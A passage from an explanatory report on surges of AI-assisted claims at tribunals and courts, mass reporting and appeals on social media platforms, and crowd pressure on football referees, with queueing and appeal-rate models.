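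The dataset cannot show that AI caused the surges. Only 25 of the 84 cases came with yearly figures, and some of those figures began rising before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. New laws, economic trouble and staff shortages also affect demand and backlogs. The dataset also cannot show how common flooding is, because the search collected only positive examples and left out surges that nobody had publicly linked to AI.

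Schmitz and colleagues argue that any other explanation would need to account for many separate officials making the same mistake. This argument has some merit, but the officials' judgments may not be independent. They read the same news about AI, and AI is a more comfortable explanation for a backlog than bad management. The selection rule also required someone to have mentioned AI, so agreement on that point within the dataset is not evidence.

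### Tribunals and ombudsmen in Australia and Britain

The Fair Work Commission, Australia's national workplace tribunal, used to receive 30,000 to 31,000 applications a year, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission president reveals perfect storm as AI funding cuts hit* (2026). Applications rose to 40,190 in 2023–24. They reached 44,075 the following year and 44,039 in just the ten months to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Australia's workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload* (2026). The ten-month figure is equivalent to about 53,000 a year.

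The Fair Work Commission's *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Apr–Jun 2025* records 1,790 disputes received that quarter under section 365 of the Fair Work Act, part of the law that protects employees' workplace rights. Its *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Oct-Dec 2025* records 2,351, a rise of 31% in two quarters, though some of the difference could be seasonal.

Justice Adam Hatcher, president of the Fair Work Commission, said "the only reasonable inference" was that AI use by potential litigants was the main cause of the surge. His first piece of evidence was the widespread AI-style language in applications, according to iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings*. That language is good evidence that people are writing with AI, but weaker evidence that they wouldn't have filed without it, since some may otherwise have used a template.

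The Fair Work Commission's *General Manager statement* (2026) lists other pressures alongside AI: more people representing themselves, budget constraints and difficulties with resources. Tight budgets can explain slower decisions but not extra filings. Self-representation is harder to separate from AI, because a chatbot may make someone feel able to do without a lawyer. AI therefore likely caused much of the increase, but nobody has measured how much.

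British employment tribunals show a similar pattern and a similar disagreement. Claims rose by 39% in a year and the backlog of individual claims by 55%, to 64,000, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. Applications for interim relief, which can keep a dismissed worker on the payroll until the case ends, used to number about 20 a year. Most tribunal offices now receive about 20 a month. The tribunals' presidents, Barry Clarke and Susan Walker, thought AI was "likely behind" this rise, and also behind more complex claims and inflated estimates of loss.

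Danielle Parsons, an employment lawyer at Irwin Mitchell, disagreed that AI was the primary cause of the delays. She pointed out that they began before generative AI was widespread and that the system had lacked resources for years. Both accounts can be partly right, because a system with no spare capacity will fall behind under a modest increase in claims, whatever the cause. These tribunals also charge nothing to bring a claim and rarely make the loser pay the winner's costs.

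The national growth in tribunal cases also appears to have more than one cause. The Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal statistics quarterly* reports that open cases across the tribunals grew by 15% in 2025/26. It attributes the rise in new cases mainly to immigration and asylum claims, though benefits, special educational needs and individual employment cases also increased.

Public ombudsmen in Britain, who investigate complaints against official bodies, also report rising demand. The Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which handles complaints about banks and insurers, told Bloomberg that AI helps some people explain their problem. But it also found that AI-written complaints can contain irrelevant material or legal arguments that don't apply in Australia. It asks people to keep complaints simple, because staff must work through long ones to find the actual issue.

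The Next Web reports that a tenant in New Zealand used AI to claim $40,000 from a landlord over problems that included unsafe drinking water and a broken dryer. The tribunal awarded $80. The tenant had some valid grounds for complaint, but the adjudicator had to work through a claim for 500 times the amount awarded to identify them.

### The test of weak claims in judicial review

In a judicial review, a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully. AI should affect these cases less than ordinary complaints, as Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, point out, because many complaint systems cost little or nothing to enter. Yet applications in England and Wales rose from 2,953 in 2024 to 3,647 in 2025, and another 2,630 arrived in the first half of 2026. At that rate the year would end with 5,260, which is 44% more than in 2025. (Guy and Tomlinson give 36%,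 a figure that results from dividing the increase by the midpoint of the two totals.)

Mr Justice Chamberlain, the judge in charge of the Administrative Court, noted a similar rise, from just under 4,000 claims a year to about 5,500. The Administrative Court's *Admin Court User Group Meeting Minutes 24.06.2026* (2026) record that the court "suspects" that people without lawyers are now filing claims with AI's help. Guy and Tomlinson treat this as an interesting theory that needs evidence. Caseloads rise and fall for many reasons, and the civil part of the court's caseload regularly passed 2,000 claims a year in the 1990s and 2000s, before AI chatbots were available to help write them.

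Permission decisions in judicial review offer one way to check whether AI is bringing in many poor claims that a lawyer would have advised against. A claimant needs a judge's permission to go to a full hearing, and the judge refuses if the case isn't arguable, so if there are many more poor claims, judges should be refusing a larger share. The comparison has to follow claims from the same period until most of them have reached that stage, which makes the newest figures hard to use. Councils faced 410 of the 1,300 applications made between April and June 2026, and judges had so far let 31 of those go ahead, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Second quarter of 2026 sees 42% rise in judicial review applications* (2026). Many of the other 379 were still waiting for a decision, so they can't be assumed to be weak.

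Of the claims from the last quarter of 2025, 170 had reached the permission stage, and judges found 21 of those (12%) to be "totally without merit", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Number of judicial review applications at "highest" since 2017, Government data shows* (2026). That percentage alone is not evidence about AI. It would have to be compared with the share at the same point in earlier years, and even then the claims that reach a judge fastest may not be typical.

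The permission test also has a limit that more data would not remove. A higher refusal rate would suggest that claims had become weaker, but it would not show who or what wrote them. An unchanged rate could mean that AI had no effect, or that it had brought in hundreds of new claims that were as good as the old ones and that judges would still have to consider.

Reading the claims doesn't settle whether AI helped write them, because people made bad legal arguments before AI too. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court judge raises concerns over litigants in person AI generated arguments* reports that Mr Justice Kimblin suspected AI had contributed to a written argument that ignored the key authorities, but accepted that this concern "may be ill-founded".

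### From a surge to a campaign

Most of these surges have no organizer. In most of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, ordinary people were using a service in good faith. The researchers did not assess how many of the claims were sound, but the student's win against SSE shows that a claim prepared with AI can be sound. Some people acted dishonestly for their own gain, such as those in Brazil who sought disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. Only a few cases involved organized attempts to overwhelm a service, including mass requests for government documents and mass challenges to entries on US voter rolls.

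The surges are poor evidence that pressure campaigns are common, but better evidence of what one could do. If people acting separately can slow down a national workplace tribunal without meaning to, an organizer could do it on purpose, possibly using only filings that the senders were entitled to make. Courts already face this problem on a small scale from vexatious litigants, who keep filing hopeless claims, but the effort of filing has kept them rare enough to deal with one at a time.

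The damage so far is limited. Schmitz and colleagues found overworked staff and requests for more money, but described the overall strain as modest compared with that caused by earlier mass comment campaigns. Senior judges expect the damage to grow. Briggs (2026), a UK Supreme Court justice, told lawyers to prepare for a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims by people without lawyers.

### Why a small increase can cause a long delay

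Imagine an office that can decide 100 cases a week. Filings arrive at random, the time each one takes is also random, and the office handles them one at a time in the order they came. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from filing to decision is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of cases the office can decide in a week and λ is the average number that arrive. The formula holds only while λ is smaller than μ.

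| Filings per week | Average time to a decision | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 weeks | 1 |
| 80 | 0.05 weeks | 4 |
| 90 | 0.10 weeks | 9 |
| 95 | 0.20 weeks | 19 |
| 99 | 1.00 week | 99 |
| 110 | No stable average | Grows by about 10 a week |

If an office can decide 100 cases a week, a rise in filings from 80 to 95 a week, or 19%, makes the average time from filing to decision four times as long. Cases sometimes bunch together by chance, and the office needs spare capacity to catch up. It has room for 20 extra decisions a week at 80 filings, but only five at 95. At 110 filings a week, the backlog reaches about 520 cases after a year and keeps growing until filings fall or the office decides more cases.

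Longer submissions can have the same effect. If the office still receives 80 filings a week but each takes about 18% longer to decide, it can manage only 85 a week. The gap between capacity and demand is again five filings a week, and the average time again quadruples.

A single burst can do lasting harm too. If a campaign sends 500 extra filings in one day to the office that normally receives 80 a week, anyone who files the next day waits about five weeks. The office can decide only 20 more cases a week than it normally receives, so it needs about 25 weeks to clear the extra work. An office with the same capacity that was already receiving 95 a week would need about 100 weeks. None of the filings has to succeed if the organizer only wants delay, for example to put off a penalty.

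Real tribunals have many adjudicators, take urgent cases first and spend much of their time waiting for evidence, so their delays run to months and won't follow the formula exactly. When an office is below capacity, waits would be much shorter if cases arrived at an even rate and all took the same time. Once more work arrives than the office can do, it has to reduce the load through fees, batching or rationing, or find more staff, because reordering the queue alone won't help.

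### What overload does to decisions

Delay is the visible effect of a surge, but overworked adjudicators may also decide cases differently. The law professor Yonathan Arbel (2025) argues in *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* that courts have historically coped with rising caseloads by shrinking people's rights. The effect of workload on decisions is hard to test because the kinds of cases usually change when more arrive. If a court starts rejecting more appeals during a surge, the judges may be rushing, or the new appeals may be worse.

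An unusual surge of immigration appeals in the United States made it possible to separate the two. In February 2002 the Attorney General promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 deportation cases. The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the Justice Department, sped up by letting single members decide most cases, often without giving reasons. Its output doubled, and more of the people who lost went on to the federal appeals courts. Most of their cases went to two of those courts, the Second Circuit, which covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and the Ninth Circuit in the west. Caseloads in both rose by more than 40%.

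Huang (2011), in *Lightened Scrutiny*, tracked civil appeals unrelated to deportation, such as contract, copyright and civil rights cases, rather than the immigration appeals themselves. Immigration appeals go straight from the agency to the appeals courts, so they could not have affected the civil cases by crowding the trial courts. Huang used the nine other regional appeals courts in his study, which received far fewer immigration cases, as a comparison.

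Before the surge, the Second Circuit overturned or sent back at least part of the trial court's ruling in about 10% of civil appeals, and the Ninth Circuit in about 13%. Huang estimates that three years into the surge, the extra load had lowered the rate by about four percentage points in each court, or roughly a third of the usual reversals. Rates in the comparison courts stayed fairly flat. The drop also appeared when he left out people without lawyers, and when he left out cases involving the federal government, whose lawyers were busy with the immigration appeals.

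The Second Circuit had gone through another shortage a few years earlier, when five of its 13 judgeships were vacant. Reversals fell sharply during that shortage and rebounded after the Senate filled four of the seats. Politics doesn't explain this well, because the departures and the new appointments both increased the share of judges appointed by Democratic presidents, yet reversals fell after the departures and rose after the appointments.

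The evidence that overload had an effect is strong for a study of this kind, but it comes from only two flooded courts, so the exact size of the effect is less certain than the statistical margins suggest. Huang warns against assuming that the same increase elsewhere would produce the same change. His data also can't show how the change happened. Judges may have read less closely, or the courts may have relied more on staff, held shorter hearings or postponed the difficult cases.

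Fewer reversals don't necessarily mean more mistakes. Huang suggests that an appeals court with little time might do more harm by second-guessing a trial judge than by deferring to one. But a civil litigant's chance of winning an appeal had come to depend on how many other people were challenging deportation orders, which has no bearing on whether the trial court was right.

A pressure campaign that floods adjudicators with one type of case could change the outcome of others. The direction of the change probably depends on which decision takes the least work. Appeals judge Ruggero Aldisert warned that affirming can be tempting under time pressure because a reversal requires a researched opinion. Where granting a complaint is quicker than refusing it, overload might instead lead an office to grant more of them. Sound claims could also suffer because they are harder to find. In 1953 Justice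 Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court worried that a judge who has to search a haystack may decide that the needle isn't worth the trouble.

### Appealing until it works

A campaign can also use cheap filings to press the same point repeatedly. Suppose that a claim deserves to lose, but each adjudicator who hears it has a 5% chance of wrongly allowing it. If every attempt is independent, the chance of at least one wrong win in n attempts is

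1 − 0.95ⁿ

which comes to 64% for 20 attempts. An adjudicator who is right 95% of the time will therefore probably give way to someone who can ask 20 times and needs to win only once. If that person stops after a win, the attempts take up nearly 13 decisions on average, so repetition adds to the queue as well. In Britain, the employment tribunal presidents thought AI was likely behind a rise in applications asking judges to reconsider a decision.

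Repeated attempts are often not independent, however. A second reviewer may read the same file, apply the same precedent or defer to the first decision. In the extreme case, 5% of bad claims convince every reviewer and the rest convince none, so resubmitting a failed claim never helps. In an intermediate case, one bad claim in ten is confusing enough to fool each reviewer half the time, and the other nine never succeed. The average chance of success on a first attempt is still 5%, but with further attempts the results soon diverge from those of independent attempts.

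| Attempts | Independent errors | One claim in ten is confusing | Every reviewer makes the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 10% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 10% | 5% |

Resubmitting the same text to the same AI judge may be close to the last column, but if the model's answers vary at random between runs, the attempts behave more like the first column. A different model may offer less of a fresh chance than it appears to, since the nine AI judges in Kohli's panel carried about as much information as two.

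The chance of success can also rise with each attempt. A refusal that explains what was missing helps the claimant prepare the next try, and revising with a chatbot takes almost no effort. The same explanation that lets someone with a sound claim supply a missing document can show someone with a bad claim which false detail to add.

Appeals exist because first decisions are sometimes wrong, but almost all of their benefit to sound claims comes in the first few attempts. If a sound claim has an 80% chance of success at each independent hearing and a bad claim has a 5% chance, a second hearing raises the sound claim's overall chance to 96% and the bad claim's to about 10%. Eighteen more hearings would add at most another four points to the sound claim's chance and 54 to the bad claim's.

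## Mass reporting and appeals on online platforms

Unlike a tribunal, which normally hears both sides before it decides, a social media platform often removes a post and hears from its author only on appeal. A false complaint can therefore cause harm before the author can respond. In the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need my girlfriend off TikTok’* (2021), the gaming creator Allen Polyakov said that he won most of his appeals against TikTok's removals. By then his videos had been down for 48 to 72 hours, and the trend he was following might have passed.

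### From a report to an appeal

In January 2025, two users reported a Facebook page that covered current affairs in Somaliland, a self-declared republic that broke away from Somalia in 1991. The page had about 90,000 followers. Meta, which owns Facebook, took it down, and the case later reached the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions. The Board's *Reporting on Somaliland Current Affairs* (2025) gives an unusually full account of what happened to the reports, though it does not suggest that anyone organized them.

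A platform first has to decide which complaints a person will review. Meta told the Oversight Board that it ranks appeals by criteria such as how widely the content is spreading, how severe the suspected violation is and how likely the content is to break the rules. Reports can also be ranked too low for human review. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Sudan’s Rapid Support Forces Video Captive* (2024) describes a video of a Sudanese paramilitary group holding a captive. Users reported the video, but Meta did not prioritize their reports for human review, and it closed one user's appeal without reviewing it. Meta removed the video only after the Board raised the case.

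TikTok removed 175.3 million videos in the last three months of 2025, and automated systems detected and took down 87% of them, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. TikTok classed 99.1% of the removals as proactive, meaning that it acted before a user reported the video. The remaining removals, about 1.6 million, followed a user report.

In the Somaliland case, a moderator decided that the page broke Meta's rules on hateful conduct and also removed four posts that nobody had reported. The administrator's account received a strike, which can lead to restrictions. Meta allows a single moderator to take down a whole page.

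When the administrator appealed, six moderators, including the one who had made the original decisions, carried out eight reviews of the four posts and upheld every removal. Meta's system automatically closed the appeal about the page itself without human review. After the Board selected the case, Meta restored everything and accepted that none of it had broken the rules. Meta blamed the failed reviews on tired moderators and on software that recorded a decision when a moderator stepped away from an open case.

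### Where the number of reports can matter

Two reports were enough to start that chain of mistakes. More reports could also move a post up the queue, if the ranking software treats many reports as a sign that the post is spreading or probably breaks the rules. Reports prompted by one organizer would then count for too much, just as copied letters do in a plain average.

The source of a report can matter as well as the number of reports. Meta has a separate channel for "Trusted Partners", a network of charities, humanitarian agencies and researchers. In the second quarter of 2024, Meta resolved 81% of their cases within five days, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

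TikTok (2021) said that mass reporting does not trigger automatic removal or make its safety team more likely to remove content. TikTok (2026) repeated that it acts on violations, not on the number of reports.

Organized reporting can do harm even if moderators give no weight to the number of reports, because each additional video they check is another chance for a mistake. Suppose that moderators wrongly remove 2% of the harmless videos they check. A creator with 200 harmless videos loses none this way if nobody reports them, but can expect to lose about four if a group reports them all.

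The number of reports might also influence how a moderator judges a borderline post. Sarah Roberts of UCLA told the Los Angeles Times that companies often treat the details of how moderators apply the rules as proprietary, so outsiders have trouble checking. TikTok's statements describe its policy, but finding out whether report counts influence its moderators would require a test that shows them the same posts with different counts attached.

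### A government office with a report button

The most detailed account of organized reporting comes from inside a local government in China. For *How Do Toothless Tigers Bite?* (2024), Zhang, Xu and Liu did three months of fieldwork in 2022 at a district office responsible for controlling online speech in an eastern city. They observed the office's daily work and interviewed 42 current and former staff.

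The office had seven formal employees to monitor more than 60 platforms in a district of over half a million people. It had no power to order a platform to delete anything, so its staff used the same report button as any other user. Their reports often failed, partly because platforms gave less weight to reports from accounts that reported too much.

The office then assembled a group of nearly 100 people, most of them civil servants on loan from other departments, to report chosen posts together. Members sometimes asked friends and relatives to join in. The targets included jokes about the new mayor's clothes, and the office also spent time on videos of teenagers smoking at school.

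According to one weekly summary, the group targeted 301 posts and platforms removed 286 of them, or 95%. The researchers estimate that this took several thousand reports, and say that such success rates were typical of what they saw. An officer told them that the stated reason for a report made no difference. He believed that companies facing a surge of reports deleted the post without review because "nobody wants the bother or to get into trouble".

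The 95% figure does not measure how much the organized reporting achieved, because nobody recorded what happened to similar posts that the group left alone or that only one person reported. If platforms would have deleted 200 of the 301 posts after a single report, the extra reports led to 86 more deletions. The staff's earlier failures suggest that extra reports did help, but the researchers give no success rate for that period.

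The figure also comes from the office's own paperwork. Local offices compete for good performance ratings, which gives staff a reason to make their results look good. But members had to send in screenshots of the platforms' replies, so they could not simply invent removals.

The result may not apply elsewhere, mainly because Chinese platforms answer to the state. Zhang and colleagues write that the companies did not know that officials controlled the reporting accounts, which would make this a test of how platforms treat ordinary complaints. But they also say the office's connections with the platforms helped make mass reporting effective. If companies suspected who was behind the reports, they may have been responding to government pressure rather than to the number of reports. Even companies that suspected nothing had reason to delete doubtful posts, because they risked punishment for leaving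 up posts the state objected to. TikTok and Facebook face different penalties in most countries, so their removal rates could be much lower.

### Networks and creators elsewhere

On August 31, 2020, Facebook suspended a network that it attributed to people in Pakistan, including 453 Facebook and 107 Instagram accounts. *Reporting for Duty* (Grossman, Ewald et al., 2020), a Stanford Internet Observatory investigation, found that the network urged users to report accounts that criticized Islam or the Pakistani government. Some of the targets belonged to the Ahmadi religious community.

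About 70,000 accounts followed at least one of the network's pages, and 1.1 million belonged to its groups. These figures measure the audience for the requests, not how many people filed a report or how many targets lost their accounts.

The Vietnamese network that Gleicher described sent complaints in bulk. Engadget's *Facebook details its takedown of a mass-harassment network* reports that its members also accused real users of being impostors and used duplicate accounts to support the accusation. A moderator who ignores the number of complaints can still believe a false complaint backed by fabricated evidence.

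*The weaponization of platform governance* (Meisner, 2023) draws on interviews with social media creators who had experienced mass reporting. The attacks left them with few sources of help and could restrict their access to the platform's support. Because Meisner selected people who had already been targeted, the interviews provide evidence of how attacks affect creators, but can't be used to estimate how often attacks happen.

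Creators usually have to infer that an attack took place. Several Black creators told the Los Angeles Times that they suspected organized reporting because TikTok had removed posts that did not seem to break any rule. Polyakov had more evidence, because strangers joined his live streams and boasted that they had got his videos taken down. Yet TikTok had cited nudity or sexual activity when it removed a video of him playing the game Fortnite, and software could make that mistake without any reports.

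People who wrote programs for mass reporting gave the newspaper conflicting accounts. One, who said he was 14, claimed that his program only sped up the removal of videos that broke the rules. Another said that his had removed harmless videos until TikTok fixed a bug. Two academics the newspaper consulted thought such programs might work, or might have worked when new, but one doubted that anyone was maintaining them. The programmers' accounts may be skewed, since anyone selling a program has reason to exaggerate what it can do and an author who fears blame has reason to understate it.

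More recent allegations are also hard to check. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *When AI moderation becomes a weapon* relays claims by Ethiopian creators that people in Ethiopia sell account takedowns, but notes that these claims need verification. TikTok replied that the article offered no concrete evidence of such services beyond "a few anecdotal opinions". TikTok is better placed than its critics to settle the matter because it can compare heavily reported videos with similar ones reported only once.

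### Who sends reports

People who report posts are not a representative sample of the public, even when nobody organizes them. Quint et al. (2026) surveyed 699 adults who had filed a report with REspect!, a German organization that takes complaints about potentially illegal posts. REspect! is a "trusted flagger" under the European Union's Digital Services Act, so platforms must prioritize its reports. The survey link appeared only after someone filed a report, so Quint et al. did not have to rely on people's claims that they had filed one. They compared this group with 1,353 people chosen to resemble the German population.

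The reporters were more often men than women, highly educated and far more politically active. In the previous year, 84% had signed a petition and half had attended a protest. They placed themselves well to the left of the general public, but the exact gap is uncertain because the two surveys used different wording for the political scale. They also gave more weight to protecting people from harm when it conflicted with free speech.

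Civic duty was users' most common reason for reporting, at 35%. Another 19% said they were advocating for a specific cause, which Quint et al. connect with the idea that groups report strategically. The 19% figure is weak evidence of coordination, since people can advocate for a cause on their own. Only 18% had reported an attack on themselves, while 39% had reported content aimed at groups they did not belong to.

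These reporters may differ from people who use a platform's own reporting button. Earlier German research cited in the paper found that 34% of the population had reported something to a platform, but only about 5% had reported something to an outside organization. Each month, between 5% and 11% of those who saw the survey link took part, and the most committed reporters were probably the most likely to do so. Attackers also ran a campaign against the reporting portal and the survey link, and the researchers discarded 156 inauthentic responses.

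The skew in who reports posts affects which posts moderators check, but it does not mean that the reports were wrong. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany whatever the politics of the person who reports it. If a platform waits for reports, illegal posts that mainly offend people who seldom report are more likely to stay up. Harmless posts that annoy frequent reporters go through more reviews, and each review is another chance for a mistake.

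### How often appeals succeed

Under the Digital Services Act, a user in the EU can appeal to the platform and then take the dispute to an independent out-of-court body. Nine of these bodies now work together in a network, according to *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026). Platforms must engage with the bodies in good faith but are not bound by their rulings. Users can challenge decisions to leave a post up as well as decisions to remove one, so a person whose report failed can try again.

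Hughes runs one of the nine, Appeals Centre Europe. It began with a grant from the trust that administers the Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act out-of-court dispute*. Users pay nothing, and RTÉ (2025) reported that the center would fund itself by charging platforms for each case. It therefore has a financial interest in receiving more disputes.

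The table combines figures from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) and Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026.

| Who decided the appeal | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms themselves, EU, first two years of the Act | 165 million | 30% |
| Out-of-court bodies, first half of 2025 | Over 1,800 reviewed | 52% of closed cases |
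| Appeals Centre, all cases where it saw the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| – platform had removed a post | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| – platform had left a post up | About 2,160 | 63% |
| – platform had suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Appeals Centre, including default rulings | 10,285 | 88% |

The 88% figure mainly reflects how often platforms failed to cooperate. If a platform does not send the disputed content within 30 days, the Appeals Centre may rule for the user by default. It did so in 7,378 cases, or 72% of its decisions, without determining whether the platform had been right. Most of these cases concerned suspended accounts. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but saw the relevant content in fewer than 150.

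The Oversight Board takes appeals from around the world but decides very few. In 2024 it received 558,235 appeals, a third more than in 2023, and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. Thirty-one of the decisions were summary decisions. The Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that these cover cases in which Meta reversed its original decision after the Board selected them. Meta evidently finds some mistakes when it reviews a case again, but most people who appeal to the Board never get that second review.

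### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

If out-of-court bodies reverse 52% of the decisions they close, it is tempting to conclude that platforms are wrong about half the time. That does not follow, because people choose which decisions to challenge. Let e be the share of all removals that are wrong. Let w be the chance that the author of a wrongly removed post appeals, and c the chance that the author of a correctly removed post does. If whoever hears the appeals is always right, the share of appeals that succeed is

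R = ew / (ew + (1 − e)c)

R equals e only when w and c are equal, that is, when authors appeal equally often whether or not the platform was right. The table shows cases where w and c differ.

| Removals that are wrong | Wronged authors who appeal | Other authors who appeal | Appeals that succeed | Removals later reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 2% | 57% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 50% | 20% | 12% | 2.5% |
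| 20% | 10% | 20% | 11% | 2.0% |

The first two platforms make the same number of mistakes, but appeals succeed almost five times as often on the first because few people there appeal without good reason. The third platform makes four times as many mistakes as the second but has a slightly lower reversal rate, because most of the people affected by its mistakes give up.

TikTok's 2026 reply cited the kind of figure in the last column as evidence of accuracy, saying it had restored fewer than 5% of the videos it removed between October and December 2025. The counts for that quarter, 8.36 million reinstated and 175.3 million removed, give 4.8%. If the restorations were correct, at least 4.8% of the removals were mistakes. The true error rate could be higher, because the figure leaves out wrongly removed videos whose creators never appealed or whose appeals failed.

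People who hear appeals also make mistakes. All four removals of the Somaliland page's posts were wrong, but before the Oversight Board stepped in, Meta's figures would have shown four appeals and no reversals.

The mix of cases also affects the reversal rate. Among posts that platforms had left up, the Appeals Centre overturned 70% of decisions about hate speech and 31% of those about misinformation. If misinformation made up a larger share of disputes next year, the overall reversal rate could fall without any platform having improved. Estimating the true error rate would require careful review of a random sample of all decisions, including those that nobody appealed.

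The published reversal rates are even less informative about mass reporting, because they do not separate posts that received one report from posts that received hundreds. A campaign's victims may be more likely than other users to appeal if they earn their living on the platform, or less likely if the attack has worn them out.

### Organized appeals

Groups also organize appeals, and in the best-documented examples they do so openly. Three civil society organizations that work against hate speech, based in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the cases in which the Appeals Centre reviewed posts that platforms had left up, nearly half the total. The Centre sided with them 68% of the time. Excluding their cases, the reversal rate for posts left up falls from 63% to roughly 58%.

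The organizations coordinated their disputes, but the center rules on each one separately. It found that most had merit, but about a third failed, so volume did not guarantee success. The 68% rate does not measure how often platforms misjudge hate speech in general, because many of the groups that file in bulk are looking for examples of failure to support a case for reform. The center knew of only a handful of successful disputes in which the platform had carried out its ruling.

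Another organization, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026. When the Appeals Centre published its report, it had reviewed 20 of them and overturned Meta's decision each time. The center received more than 3,000 disputes that March, its busiest month, and attributes the volume to strong engagement from such groups. Over the year, it took an average of 65 days to reach a decision.

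Little evidence exists so far about appeals written with AI. The European Commission, the Appeals Centre and the Oversight Board do not count them separately in their figures. The Appeals Centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, but it also started covering Instagram and suspended accounts in that time, so the growth is not a sign of AI use. The center's form is also short, so staff may have little chatbot prose to notice.

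## Crowd and media pressure on referees, jurors and judges

Outsiders cannot easily find out whether moderators judge a post more harshly because hundreds of people have complained about it. Football offers conditions much closer to an experiment. In a league such as Germany's Bundesliga, each pair of teams plays twice a season, once at each team's stadium, so referees apply the same rules to the same teams in front of opposite crowds. About nine in ten spectators at a Bundesliga match support the home team, and television records thousands of the referees' decisions. When the pandemic emptied the stadiums in spring 2020, most leagues went on playing.

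### Extra time for the home side

A football referee adds a few minutes at the end of a match to make up for stoppages, and has some freedom over how many. *Favoritism under social pressure* (Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast, 2005) found that referees in Spain added more time in close games when the home team was behind and less when it was ahead. Arrondel, Duhautois and Françon report in *How (absent) fans influenced football during the COVID 19 pandemic?* (2024) that added time was 35% above average when the home team trailed by one goal and 29% below average when it led by one. Referees showed no such bias in games that were not close, where a few more minutes would rarely change the result.

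Garicano and colleagues concluded that referees favored home teams to satisfy the crowd, partly because the bias grew with attendance. *Favoritism under multiple sources of social pressure* (Békés, Borza and Fleck, 2024) tested that conclusion on 6,667 matches in Europe's five leading men's leagues in which one goal separated the teams after 90 minutes. Referees added 13 seconds more stoppage time when the home team was losing than when it was winning, and the bias looked much the same in empty stadiums.

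Békés and colleagues suspect instead that the host clubs' influence causes the bias. Referees often spend the whole day on the club's premises, where its staff look after them and its star players can confront them. The bias was about 23 seconds for clubs that finished in the top six and 11 seconds for the rest. Referees who favoured home teams more did not get more work in the prestigious European competitions, which counts against a career motive.

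The results from empty stadiums do not rule out the crowd as a cause of the bias. The bias fell by an estimated one second without crowds, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 11 seconds to a rise of 9, so the crowd could have caused half the bias or none of it. Successful clubs also have more television viewers and more newspapers ready to attack a referee, and closing a stadium does not remove that audience. Békés and colleagues note that a mistake against a top team may attract massive media coverage.

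### Matches without a crowd

Before the pandemic, football authorities sometimes closed a stadium to fans to punish a club, for example because its fans had been violent or racist. Reade, Schreyer and Singleton (*Eliminating supportive crowds reduces referee bias*, 2022) collected data on 160 matches played behind closed doors between 2002 and early 2020, mostly in Italy. For 97 of these matches, they found at least one match between the same teams at the same ground, with fans present, within two calendar years. They also adjusted for the teams' strength and form and for the referee.

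Visiting teams received about 20% fewer yellow cards (formal cautions from the referee) when the stadium was empty, while home teams' cards did not clearly change. The paper's headline estimate is that the gap between the two teams narrowed by over a third of a card per match. This estimate is less secure than the 20% figure, because it shrinks to 0.23 of a card and could be due to chance when matches are compared only with others between the same two teams.

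The much larger samples from 2020 gave similar results. *Experimental Effects of an Absent Crowd on Performances and Refereeing Decisions* (Bryson, Dolton and colleagues, 2020) found that visitors received fewer cards without a crowd. *How does spectator presence affect football?* (Wunderlich, Weigelt and colleagues, 2021) compared 1,006 matches without spectators with earlier matches. In the 2019–20 season, visitors averaged 0.33 more yellow cards than their hosts when spectators were present and 0.15 fewer when they were absent. But Arrondel and colleagues cite a study of Sweden's top women's league in which visitors received more cards without a crowd.

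The effect on results is less certain. In Reade and colleagues' raw data, home teams won 46% of matches with fans and 36% without. After their adjustments, home advantage fell by only 0.13 goals a match, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 21 published studies of pandemic football that they reviewed, 20 reported some decline in home advantage, but eight of those found that the decline varied between leagues. Home advantage had also been shrinking for several years, so comparing pandemic matches with much older seasons can exaggerate how much of the decline was due to missing crowds.

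Even studies of overlapping sets of matches disagree. Arrondel and colleagues found that home teams became significantly less likely to win, but Wunderlich and colleagues measured a decline that was not statistically significant. Wunderlich and colleagues also found a home advantage in 5,624 German amateur matches, which draw almost no spectators, and concluded that crowds are not the main cause of home advantage.

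A crowd affects players as well as referees. In Wunderlich and colleagues' data, the home team's usual lead in shots fell by more than half when the stands were empty. A team that attacks less has to defend more and may commit more fouls, so some of the change in cards probably came from how the teams played.

Reade and colleagues tried to separate changes in refereeing from changes in player behaviour by counting cards per foul. The number of fouls by visiting teams did not clearly change in empty stadiums, but those teams received one card fewer for every 22 fouls. This supports a change in refereeing, although the analysis had only 35 closed-door matches and a foul is recorded only if the referee calls it. In a laboratory experiment that they cite, Nevill and colleagues had qualified English referees judge possible fouls with and without background noise. The noise made the referees less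 certain and more favourable to the home team, and it could not have changed how the players behaved.

### Why yellow cards and not goals

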